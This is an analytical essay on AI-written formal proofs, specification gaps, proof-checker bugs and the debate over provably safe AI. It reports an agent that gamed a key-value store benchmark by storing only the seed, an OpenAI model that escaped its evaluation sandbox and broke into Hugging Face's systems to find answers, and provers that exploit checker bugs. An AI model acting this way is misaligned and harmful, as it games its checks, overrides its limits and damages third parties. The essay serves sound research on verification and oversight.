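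A small team using frontier AI models needed about six weeks to build a formal model of x86 programs and prove a first substantial result in it. Later proofs can reuse the formal model and much of the supporting work. seL4's tools are also reusable, but they took much longer to build. Zellic has not yet covered multithreaded programs or the dynamically linked programs that most people use.

### Signal's encryption

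Google DeepMind chose a target whose property is harder to state than "no crash". In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) report that agents called AlphaProof Code verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. They say the proof is over three million lines of Lean, while EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) puts it at about 6.5 million.

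Verifying the code itself helps because a coding mistake can expose secrets even when the protocol's design is secure. According to EconoTimes, the proofs cover selected guarantees for a test program that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. They do not cover the whole app, or even all of Signal's cryptographic library.

*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the work took four weeks. Human experts decided what to prove, the agents wrote the proofs, and people had to review only about 1% of the code base. DeepMind also tested the system by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure.

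That is more informative than a failed attempt to prove security, which might only mean the prover was not good enough. But two bugs are too few to estimate how often the system would catch bugs. Signal's code is also public, so the model may have learned about the original fixes in training.

No prover can currently prove that Signal's messages stay secret without assuming that the underlying mathematical problems are hard for an attacker to solve. An unconditional proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem.

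### How much labour do the agents save?

Category Labs gives the clearest estimate of time saved on a single proof. In July 2025, its engineers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that accepted transactions can pay their fees. They would "not be surprised" if agents could now do more than 95% of that work, reducing the human time to less than a week. This is a guess by people who already know how the proof goes. The proof itself covers a model of the design, which rests on seven assumptions about how Monad executes transactions. The engineers later proved that the C++ code for one of the two checks matches the model, but had not yet verified the other, which is in Rust.

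In 1995, Andrew Wiles published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard launched a community project in 2024 to translate the proof into Lean, and people expected it to take years. Anthropic reports that a team of Claude agents finished a complete translation in 11 days in 2026. The translation has 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics.

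The agents produced about six billion tokens of output, or roughly 200,000 per theorem and 460 per line of the final proof. Most of that output was therefore reasoning and failed attempts. Humans contributed to the mathematics only by occasionally setting priorities, such as asking the agents to finish a particular theorem soon.

Organisation mattered as well as the model's capability. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of what they had done and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of which theorems depend on which others. An agent can pick an unproved theorem from the map and work on it alone, using the other theorems without reading their proofs. The work of verifying a large program can be divided in a similar way, with one agent proving that the memory allocator works while another relies on that result to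 verify the parser.

Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem was easier than verifying software in one important way, because Claude followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument and so had a detailed plan and good reason to think that the theorem was true. Someone verifying an unfamiliar library has neither, and the hundreds of bugs in the Anthropic project show that the first statement they try to prove is often false. But few libraries depend on such deep mathematics.

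Formal proofs clearly take much less effort than they used to, but we can't tell from these figures how much less in general. The Fermat project compares 11 days with an expectation of "years", the Signal project took four weeks with an unstated amount of computing, and Category Labs offers an estimate for one proof. To measure the change properly, researchers would need to have people and agents verify the same property of the same program, and count the failed attempts and the time people spent choosing the statement to prove.

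### Has this reached the weights of a neural network?

All of these projects concern mathematics or conventional software, and none of their theorems describes how a large trained network behaves. Some related work concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips and do the arithmetic inside neural networks. (They are unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* mentions that the company SF-Tensor is formalising PTX, a low-level language for NVIDIA's chips, to prove that GPU kernels are correct.

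A proof that a program used to run AI models always multiplies two tables of numbers correctly would rule out some serious errors, but it would hold whatever the numbers are. It would apply equally to a model that gives sound medical advice and one that explains how to make a poison, since the two can run on identical code and differ only in their weights.

An AI prover could help the specialised verifiers that already check narrow properties of a neural network's weights. But the projects on ordinary software had two advantages that a large network lacks. The fuzz tests supplied a precise statement to prove, and the programmers had written the code with features that made the statement true, such as a limit on nesting.

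Neural networks are also harder to repair than ordinary software when a proof fails. If a parser is missing a check, a developer can add a few lines and keep most of the proof. Repairing a network usually requires further training, which can change millions of weights at once, and the prover may have to start again.

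## Whether the proved statement is the right one

Suppose someone has proved that the small program guarding a drug pump never orders a dose above 10 millilitres. The pump can still harm people even though the proof is correct. The people who chose the limit may have considered only adults, and 8 millilitres may be too much for a small child. This is an example of the specification gap. The motor may also wear until it delivers 12 millilitres when the program orders 10, which is an example of the environment gap.

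Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify either gap as closed for software that serves changing needs in a changing world. If they are right, part of the verification gap is as wide as before, even though proofs are easy to produce in 2026.

### The database that stored nothing

Their main example is a key-value store, a database that files each value under a key and returns it on request. An AI agent tasked with making one faster produced a version that had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test. The benchmark generated its test values by applying a fixed procedure to a starting number, called a seed. The agent's program kept only the seed and regenerated each value when a test read it. A customer's photographs can't be regenerated from a seed, so the store would have lost them.

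Both gaps contributed. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its clients supply, and the test values were predictable, unlike real ones. Less predictable tests would have exposed this trick but left the requirement unwritten. A formal proof could also have missed the problem by correctly establishing that the program returns the right value for every request in the assumed traffic.

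### Why more proof does not close the gaps

Closing the specification gap would require showing that the written requirements allow exactly the behaviour that the responsible people would accept in every situation the system might meet. Asking those people about each situation would not be enough, because much of what they want is tacit. Krentsel and colleagues, for example, admit that they had not thought to state that a store must store things. People also discover what they want through use. A company may realise only after an agent has paid out a four-figure refund that a human should approve large ones. Nor can anyone list all the situations in advance, since this would take a complete description of everything in the world that could affect the program.

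The environment gap is hard to close for a related reason. A proof covers every case its assumptions describe, but engineers have to examine the real world to find out whether those assumptions omit something. They can add motor wear to their model of the pump and prove the program safe again, but the new model may still omit air bubbles. Testing the real system avoids some of these assumptions, but large outages and break-ins are too expensive or dangerous to stage, and conditions change after the test.

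A security incident in July 2026 shows how such an assumption fails. Evaluators were running an OpenAI model on a cybersecurity benchmark in a sandbox they believed was isolated. The model found a previously unknown flaw in the software the sandbox used to fetch packages, and reached the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the benchmark's answers. A proof about what the model could do inside an isolated sandbox would have assumed the isolation, which did not hold.

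The argument does not apply to every system. Suppose people want an 8-bit adder to output (*x* + *y*) mod 256 for each of its 65,536 pairs of inputs, and care about nothing else. Engineers can state that requirement exactly and prove it for an idealised digital circuit, so Krentsel and colleagues consider both gaps closed. Checking whether the chip still adds correctly when it overheats would require extending both the requirement and the model.

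### What kind of limit is this?

This argument rests on observations about people and the world, not on a theorem like Rice's, and its conclusion fails where those observations do, as with the adder. More proving power would not remove the limit, even if it came from a practical proof that P = NP or a device that solved the halting problem, because no amount of reasoning about the pump's program reveals that a hospital will use the pump on children. The limit most resembles the one on finite testing. More computation cannot extract information that the evidence does not contain, but new evidence can supply it.

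Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, make the stronger claim that no machine can check, even in principle, whether a formal statement matches an informal question. They draw on a 1988 argument by James Fetzer. To check mechanically that a formal statement *S* expresses an informal question *Q*, we need a formal version of *Q*, say *S*′. Someone must then check that *S*′ expresses *Q*, and the regress ends only when a person judges that a formal statement means what people intended.

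This shows that the match can't have a complete formal proof, but not that the final judge has to be human. A specialist who reads *S* and judges that it expresses *Q* hasn't proved it either. A language model can make the same kind of judgement, and researchers can measure how often it agrees with specialists. In mathematics, where the meaning of a conjecture is mostly public, models could become more reliable than specialists at this. Software is different because a requirement is right only if the people responsible for the system would accept it. Krentsel and colleagues say that agents lack the authority to decide this for those people, however well the agents predict their answer.

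### Could a better model find out what people want?

A capable model can ask good questions. Krentsel and colleagues suggest that agents look for cases where two plausible readings of a requirement lead to different behaviour, and ask people about them. For instance, "at most 10 millilitres" could apply to each dose or to each hour, and a patient who presses the button six times in an hour would receive 60 millilitres on the first reading and 10 on the second. An agent can also stop and ask when a case is unlike its past ones, such as the first four-figure refund after thousands of refunds below a hundred dollars.

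Models could propose specifications for people to correct, or simulate the users and query the simulation. Krentsel and colleagues reply that a simulator trained on past judgements may match all of them and still differ from the users on unseen cases. If nurses have approved hundreds of doses between 2 and 9 millilitres, all for adults, their record fits both "up to 10 millilitres is fine" and "up to 10 millilitres is fine for adults".

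That objection applies to anything learned from examples. It rules out a certificate, but a simulator that was wrong about one question in 10,000 could still save a lot of work. The bigger worry is that developers would use it to choose among designs. A coding agent that tries thousands of designs and keeps the one with the best simulator score will tend to find designs that the simulator scores too highly. The key-value store is what this kind of search produces, so a low average error rate may offer little protection.

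Krentsel and colleagues expect stronger agents to resolve common, well-documented problems on their own but leave rarer ones unresolved. A storage agent might learn how deletion normally works but not whether deleted files should stay deleted after someone restores a backup. Each further omission may then take more effort to find. They present this as an expectation and ask researchers to measure it.

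### When the model writes its own specification

The best measurements so far come from *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote a formal specification for each of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, along with a proof that a correct fix satisfies it. In one issue, a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, an enormous box would also pass.

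Ma and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to fix the issues with different amounts of help. The ranges cover three verification tools.

| What the model received | Issues whose hidden tests the fix passed |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

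Verification brought no clear benefit when the model chose what to verify. In a separate trial that asked only for a specification and code that satisfied it, 56% of the specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only some of the functions that mattered and put no constraints on the rest, so the proof was correct but applied to only part of the task. The auditors were language models, so these figures are estimates.

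The agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the accepted fix and the hidden tests, so their success doesn't show that a better model would write better specifications without them. Ma and colleagues found that, for a minority of issues, the behaviour the tests check appears only in the developers' discussion or in the fix itself. Part of the ten-point gain therefore comes from information that the issue does not contain. A stronger model might guess that information more often, but otherwise it would have to ask.

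Tests did not settle the matter either. For 26.8% of the 500 issues, an auditor found an input on which the model's patch was wrong although it had passed every hidden test. (Ma and colleagues give this as a share of the passing patches, but since only 85% passed, that share is nearly a third.)

A specification can also be too coarse to describe the task. Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks, 22 of which made no change that could be described by a specification of computed values. One renamed six commands in a web browser. The old and new code satisfy the same specification, so a proof cannot show that the task was done. For another of these tasks, in the server-configuration tool Ansible, two of the verification tools had seemed to distinguish the old code from the new, because the formal model of the old code gave results that the real code never gives. Ma and colleagues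 withdrew both versions.

### Ten theorems and 218 new definitions

Mathematicians face the specification gap whenever they translate a conjecture into Lean. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that a model had found and then formalised. Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 megabytes of Lean proofs, which the kernel checks, and only 55.6 kilobytes of statements, which people need to read. However, the statement files introduce 218 new definitions instead of relying on those in Lean's mathematical library, which many people have examined. One file defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP. OpenAI's records list the statements as "agent-reviewed", although this doesn't prove that no human read them.

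One result was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which holds that certain infinite groups are determined by algebras built from them. Within a day, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail one of the conjecture's conditions, which requires every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. The dispute was still unresolved four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi think that it depends on whether the lemmas about this condition apply to the groups in the construction, and that reading the formal statement cannot settle this.

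That diagnosis seems wrong. They also report that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, a kernel that accepts the proof has checked that the groups meet the condition, and it would have rejected a lemma that didn't apply. A reader still has to examine the other definitions. The definition of property (T), a further condition in the conjecture, covers only some of the spaces that the usual definition does, and a specialist has to judge whether this matters.

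*ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity* (2026) now gives a separate counterexample to the conjecture. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error in any main result. This is moderate evidence, because they took part in the review project and one assessment asked for major revisions. Human checking has its own faults. Reviewers reported an error in another of the proofs, then withdrew the report when they found that software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from a PDF. The missing bar had turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

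Elsewhere, auditors have found clearer mismatches. *ProofVMM* (2026) examines ten Lean projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. Two projects marked "Proved" had established their claims only for a fixed grid of numbers or a finite table, not in general. Careful human work can go wrong too. Kallel and El Louadi describe a detail in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how densely spheres can fill space. The theorem bounds the density inside a ball of radius *r* by π/√18 + *c*/*r*, where *c* may depend on the packing, although the intended statement had one *c* for all packings. The order of two quantifiers was wrong. (For any single packing, *c*/*r* still shrinks to nothing as *r* grows, so the famous bound survives.)

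These audits are feasible because the statements are much shorter than the proofs. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), the team and one of the original mathematicians read the main theorem and traced every definition it uses down to Lean's basic notions. Further proofs can also reduce how much people have to read. Krentsel and colleagues mention having models formalise the same conjecture independently and checking that the versions are equivalent. A misreading then goes unnoticed only if every version shares it, which is quite possible if the same model wrote them all.

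### Bugs underneath the proof

A proof also takes its tools for granted. In April 2026, the author of *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* had a Claude agent attack lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file below a gigabyte. (On its own, that theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that changed nothing.)

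In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To make room for *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, computed in 64 bits. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. A 156-byte file could trigger this error, which is essentially the same as the one in the list-copying program. The agent also found that the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about, could run out of memory.

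Faults in the kernel are worse, because they can make it accept a false theorem. According to the Lean (2026) release notes for 22 July, Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it required malicious code running in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to cheat. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that relied on a different bug in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix an hour after receiving the report. Another Lean (2026) release in August closed more loopholes in the same area.

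In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean apparently accepting a tiny, nonsensical proof. The company had used GPT-5.6 to find the cause, which was in a string-splitting function rather than the kernel.

All of these are ordinary engineering mistakes, which programmers made and other programmers can correct. Errors in copying a published standard into a specification are the same kind of mistake. Symbolic Software (2026) reported two such errors in a verified library by the company Cryspen, in the specification of ML-KEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Cryspen had said that nobody had found bugs in its verified code. Gödel's second theorem prevents Lean's logic from proving its own consistency, but none of these bugs came from an inconsistency in that logic.

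A second, independently written checker catches many kernel bugs. For example, the checker nanoda did not share the bug behind the Collatz "disproof". But according to the notes for 28 July in Lean (2026), a single proof can exploit one bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in the second checker, as Kumar had demonstrated. Human mathematicians rarely stumble on such a combination. An AI prover that is rewarded for every accepted proof has more incentive to find one, and gets better at finding them as it becomes more capable. The same ability also helps developers find the bugs first.

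Keles wants people to say which properties of a piece of software they have proved, rather than call it "formally verified". He observes that correctness gets harder to define as software gets closer to its users. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat, for which no formula exists.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

Advocates of provably safe AI want to use these methods to guard against the dangers of advanced AI itself. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI systems, and the hardware they run on, should carry machine-checked proofs that they meet human requirements. AI would find the proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple checker. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out a broader programme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Its three parts are a model of the world, a specification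 of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI's actions satisfy the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) objected that formal verification works on fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set. Even with the rules, engineers would need accurate data about the world's initial state. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, thinks that specifying biological harm would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software, but doubts that this can replace work on the safety of generally capable AI, partly because developers who built only verified tools would fall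 behind.

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but disagreed about their implications. He replied that testing may be enough when real use resembles the tests, but that attackers look for unusual inputs that testers never tried. He expected AI to make skilled attacks widely available, so that software and hardware would need proofs to deserve any confidence. He also expected AI to help write those proofs.

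Since then, the AI-written proofs about open-source libraries and Signal have supported Omohundro's view of what provers would achieve. But they don't answer Dickson's main objection, because they concern computers. Engineers design a processor to follow a written list of rules, its instruction set, and no such list exists for a human cell.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model good enough to support a useful bound, not a perfect one. But the bound holds only if the model is accurate, and Krentsel and colleagues note that a model learned from data still has to be checked against reality. Some useful guarantees require modelling very little of the world. For example, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesiser's software refuses every order without a valid approval code. The proof would not show that the approved sequences are harmless, so someone who understands the biology would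 still have to decide which orders to approve.

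## What each view predicts, and how forecasts have fared

Omohundro and Dickson disagree largely about the future, so events can settle part of their dispute. Anyone who thinks a particular limit is the main obstacle to verification should expect a particular pattern as models improve, although no event could refute Rice's theorem itself.

### What should happen as models improve

Each row below assumes that one of the four kinds of limit is the main obstacle.

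| Main obstacle | Cost | Coverage | Remaining failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability | Falls for programs with proofs that a model can find | Grows, but some programs stay undecided whatever people spend | Programs with no known proof or counterexample |
| Computational hardness | Falls where someone finds structure to exploit, otherwise grows exponentially with size | Grows more from new methods than from faster computers | Large networks and deliberately hidden triggers |
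| Finite testing | Each test gets cheaper, but the number needed stays the same | Grows with the number of tests | Failures that are too rare for the tests or of a kind they leave out |
| Labour and tools | Falls steeply | Spreads to longer and more ordinary programs | Wrong specifications and wrong assumptions about real use |

The prediction about labour is the easiest to put into numbers. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, written around the end of 2025, estimates that proof effort grows with the square of a program's length. With seL4 as the reference, a program of *n* lines takes

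20 × (*n* / 10,000)² / *s* person-years,

where *s* is the speed-up from AI. A program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years without AI and 200 with a tenfold speed-up. Because of the square, making proofs a hundred times cheaper only makes programs ten times as long affordable. If labour is the main obstacle, the longest fully verified programs should grow at about that rate. If they stayed near 10,000 lines while proofs became far cheaper, something else would be in the way. (The formula rests on a single project, so the rate is very uncertain.)

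If undecidability mattered much for ordinary software, provers would keep failing to find either a proof or a counterexample for a steady share of real programs. One could test this by giving each new model the cases the last one couldn't settle. If each new model solves most of them, the earlier failures came from engineering limits. Galois wrote that nobody yet knows which verification tasks improve with scale, and the results of such a test would help show which do.

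Two talks published by FAR.AI suggest opposite expectations for neural networks. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal tools. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark would have the network write out what it has learned as ordinary code with a proof, so that the network itself doesn't need to be verified. He conjectures that "the extractable fraction of the knowledge of a neural network grows with intelligence".

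Both views could be right, since extracting code from a model doesn't require anyone to verify its weights. To test the conjecture, researchers could fix a list of tasks and count, for each new model, how many the extracted, verified code performs as well as the model does. The list would have to include tasks like recognising a tumour in a scan, because success at sorting numbers would be weak evidence for the conjecture.

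### How dated forecasts have fared

Several forecasts are specific enough to compare with events. Goldhaber and Omohundro made theirs in the summer of 2024 in *Provably Safe AI*, an essay with the same title as Tegmark's talk. Keles, Kleppmann and Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* added others in 2025.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Goldhaber and Omohundro: theorem proving "at the level of human PhD's is likely about two years away" | Correct |
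| Summer 2024 | Goldhaber and Omohundro: in two years, a tool may produce "a formally verified implementation in an afternoon" | Plausible for small programs, not shown for large ones |
| 9 March 2025 | Keles: "LLMs can indeed succeed in all domains with perfect oracles" | Supported in mathematics, too broad to confirm |
| 2025 | Galois: models may soon "prove theorems as well or better than human experts" | Correct by the following year |
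| Around the end of 2025 | *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*: speed-ups of "3-10x over the next few years" are most plausible | Probably too low for writing proofs |
| 8 December 2025 | Kleppmann: formal verification is "likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future" | Depends on what "mainstream" means |

AI formalisation has advanced quickly since the Galois forecast. In 2025 an engineer at Galois used Claude Code to formalise a 2009 paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. It got about halfway, with 2,535 lines of Lean, and he thought he would have been faster by hand. The worst delays came from rare conceptual mistakes that Lean accepted. Claude wrote its misunderstanding into the comments and later relied on them. The next year, a team of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

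The forecast of a 3–10x speed-up was conditional on nobody making a major effort to accelerate verification with AI. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many start-ups then made such an effort, so the forecast hasn't really been tested. No project described here has fully verified a program near 500,000 lines, a length the same essay described as out of reach without a major effort.

It is harder to say whether verification has gone mainstream. Keles wrote in December 2025 that AI was making it mainstream, and in November 2026 that AI "has" done so. Keles cites the growing number of start-ups, the size of the new proofs and the interest from people who lead popular coding tools. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the world's software by ten and its "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. If so, the verified share has grown a hundredfold, but from almost nothing. If it began at one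 line in a million, it would now be one in ten thousand.

Kleppmann started from a different measure, how many industrial engineers use formal methods, and noted that few do, even for aircraft and medical devices. Scoring his forecast by that measure would require a survey of engineers. A very small Manifold prediction market based on his post, *Will formal verification become "mainstream" before 2031?*, gave a 17% chance in May 2026. A trader who expects "mainstream" to mean that most programmers write specifications could bet "no" and still agree with Keles about the past year.

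Kleppmann also predicted that the difficulty would move from proofs to specifications, and Keles remarked in March 2025 that people can only push verification "up to a different layer", not hand it over. Both claims have held up well, since models now write the proofs and people have to examine the definitions.

Progress in practical security has been slower. Goldhaber and Omohundro described a hopeful scenario, not a forecast, in which a model fine-tuned in 2025 rewrites the world's code and software vulnerabilities "rapidly disappear". In October 2026 Claude was still finding hundreds of bugs in heavily tested libraries. Proofs also don't help until people install the verified code. Developers worked for ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the encryption used on the web, but few people adopted it. Its interface differs from the popular OpenSSL's, so applications would need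 to be rewritten to use it.

The accurate forecasts were mostly about finding proofs that exist, which no theorem in this debate rules out. They count against people who expected proofs to stay hard to produce, but not against Agarwal or Gumbau Mezquita, whose theorems concern verifiers for whole classes of systems.

A bet from 2024 tests whether proofs can cover physical objects, which is closer to Dickson's objection. Goldhaber and Omohundro had proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. A sceptic who had declined to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* bet $10,000 against $1,000 that this would fail. The sceptic wins if nobody has both a formally verified design and three working copies by the end of 2026, or if someone picks the lock by the end of 2027.

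The bettors found "pick" hard to define and appointed an arbiter. A reader raised the same difficulty in May 2026 in a comment on Hackaday's *Defeating The [Works By Design]’s Unpickable Lock* (2026), saying that unpickable locks exist only if we limit the effort a picker may spend. A proof that a lock is unpickable would need to state that limit.

### Will checking become the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's capacity to check AI's work will limit how much the economy gains from it. Their model compares two costs for each task. The cost for an agent to do it is

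*c*ₐ = *H* / (*K* × *A*),

where *H* measures the task's complexity, *K* is computing power and *A* is the available knowledge, public and private. The cost for a person to check the result is

*c*ₕ = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before a mistake comes to light and *S* is the expert's experience. For a compiler error, *t* is milliseconds, but for an investment it may be years. Agents can take over a task once *c*ₐ falls below a person's wage, and people can check it if *c*ₕ fits the budget.

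Suppose agents can afford to do 40 of every 100 tasks and people can afford to check 30. Ten times the computing power divides *c*ₐ by ten, which might raise the agents' share to 90. It does not change *c*ₕ, so people can still check only 30. The difference, which Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap, grows from 10 percentage points to 60.

This result comes from the assumption that computing power does not affect the cost of checking. For some tasks it clearly does, since a proof assistant can check a long proof without an expert reading it. Catalini and colleagues accept that mathematical proofs are easy to verify, and they count any check a machine can perform, such as a unit test, as part of doing the task. So the checking that remains is scarce and human partly by definition. Their testable claim is that this remainder will be large and valuable.

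The model also has a problem in how it treats expertise. Catalini and colleagues argue that as AI takes over entry-level work, fewer people will gain experience, which raises the cost of checking. Murray's MIT Sloan article, *Seeing real value from AI*, reports research cited in their paper that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 16%. Elsewhere, though, the paper by Catalini and colleagues supposes that wages rise faster than experience. If four times the experience commands eight times the wage, checking costs twice as much, so by the same formula a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. Both claims could hold if wages depend on how scarce experts are as well as how experienced each one is, but the formula does not separate the two.

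People who expect models to check better than trained experts argue that checking is also a task, and that it gets easier as models improve. The Galois engineer expected that theorem proving would eventually no longer need experts. Models have already found bugs that years of human review and automated testing missed. Catalini and colleagues allow for an AI checker in their model, whose cost falls as computing power grows, but they warn that it may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

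How much this matters depends on the alternative. Suppose agents produce 100,000 pieces of work, 1,000 of them contain an error, and experts have time to check 2,000 pieces.

| Who checks | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
| Experts, who catch every error in the 2,000 pieces they read | 980 |
| An AI that reads everything and misses 10% of errors | 100 |
| An AI that reads everything and misses 90% of errors, because it shares the agents' blind spots | 900 |

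Even the bad AI checker leaves slightly fewer errors than the experts do, but a manager might mistake it for the good one and give the agents riskier work. The experts could prevent this by checking 2,000 pieces that the AI has approved. They would find about 18 errors if the AI misses 90% of errors and about 2 if it misses 10%. They would then be spending their limited time on measuring the checker. This check works only if the experts can recognise the errors, and it needs larger samples as errors become rarer.

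Expert judgement matters most on tasks with no quick test of success. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first evaluation of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents had written. One round of reviews can show a gap, but not that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluation with better models. It would count against their view if reviewers began to accept the agents' papers as often as papers written by people.

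### Rewriting "Will AI be able to verify AI?"

Two people could answer this question differently without disagreeing, since the one who says "no" may be thinking of Rice's theorem and the one who says "yes" of the proofs about Signal. A usable question has to specify the systems, the property, the verifier's access, the errors it may make and the resources it may use. The examples below specify all five, and the last column gives the answer where one follows from a theorem.

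| Systems | Property | Access | Allowed error | Cost limit | Can a verifier do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs, with unlimited memory | Never orders a dose above 10 ml | Code | None, and it must answer yes or no | Any finite time | No |
| All programs, with unlimited memory | Never orders a dose above 10 ml | Code | No false approvals, but it may answer "don't know" | Any finite time | Yes, trivially |
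| All ReLU networks | Output stays below a given number whenever inputs are between 0 and 1 | Weights | None, and it must answer yes or no | Polynomial time | No, unless P = NP |
| Any system | Fails less than once in a million uses | Random tests only | At most a 5% chance of approving a worse system, and it must approve a perfect one | 2 million tests | No |
| 1,000 C libraries, listed in advance | No memory errors on inputs below 64 MB | Compiled code | None, with a proof or a counterexample for at least 900 | $10,000 per library, by the end of 2028 | No theorem decides |
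| One named medical chatbot | Gives harmful advice less than once in 10,000 answers, as a panel of doctors judges it | Weights and answers | At most a 5% chance of approving a worse chatbot | $5 million, by the end of 2028 | No theorem decides |

There is no point in adding a deadline to the question about all programs, because the answer is "no" for every date. In the version that allows "don't know" as an answer, a verifier could succeed by always giving that answer. We could prevent this, and make the question worth asking, by requiring the verifier to approve at least 80% of the safe programs on a list fixed in advance.

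For ReLU networks, a forecaster has to estimate the chance that P = NP and that someone finds the algorithm. That chance is probably small, but the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a reason not to treat it as zero.

The answer about random tests is "no" because this failure rate and confidence level require about 3 million tests. Using fewer tests requires changing the question, for example by allowing access to the weights.

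The question about C libraries is an ordinary forecast, and the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem make a "yes" more likely. The list should be fixed in advance so that a company can't pick libraries its prover has already handled. Counterexamples have to count too, since a library with a real memory error cannot be proved safe.

The theory of testing helps with planning the chatbot's evaluation but does not predict the result. A panel that found no harmful advice in 30,000 randomly chosen answers would meet the 5% requirement. Reviewing them at $100 each would cost $3 million, which is within the budget. So the forecast depends mostly on whether the chatbot is good enough to pass, whether the sample resembles real use and whether the doctors can recognise harmful advice.
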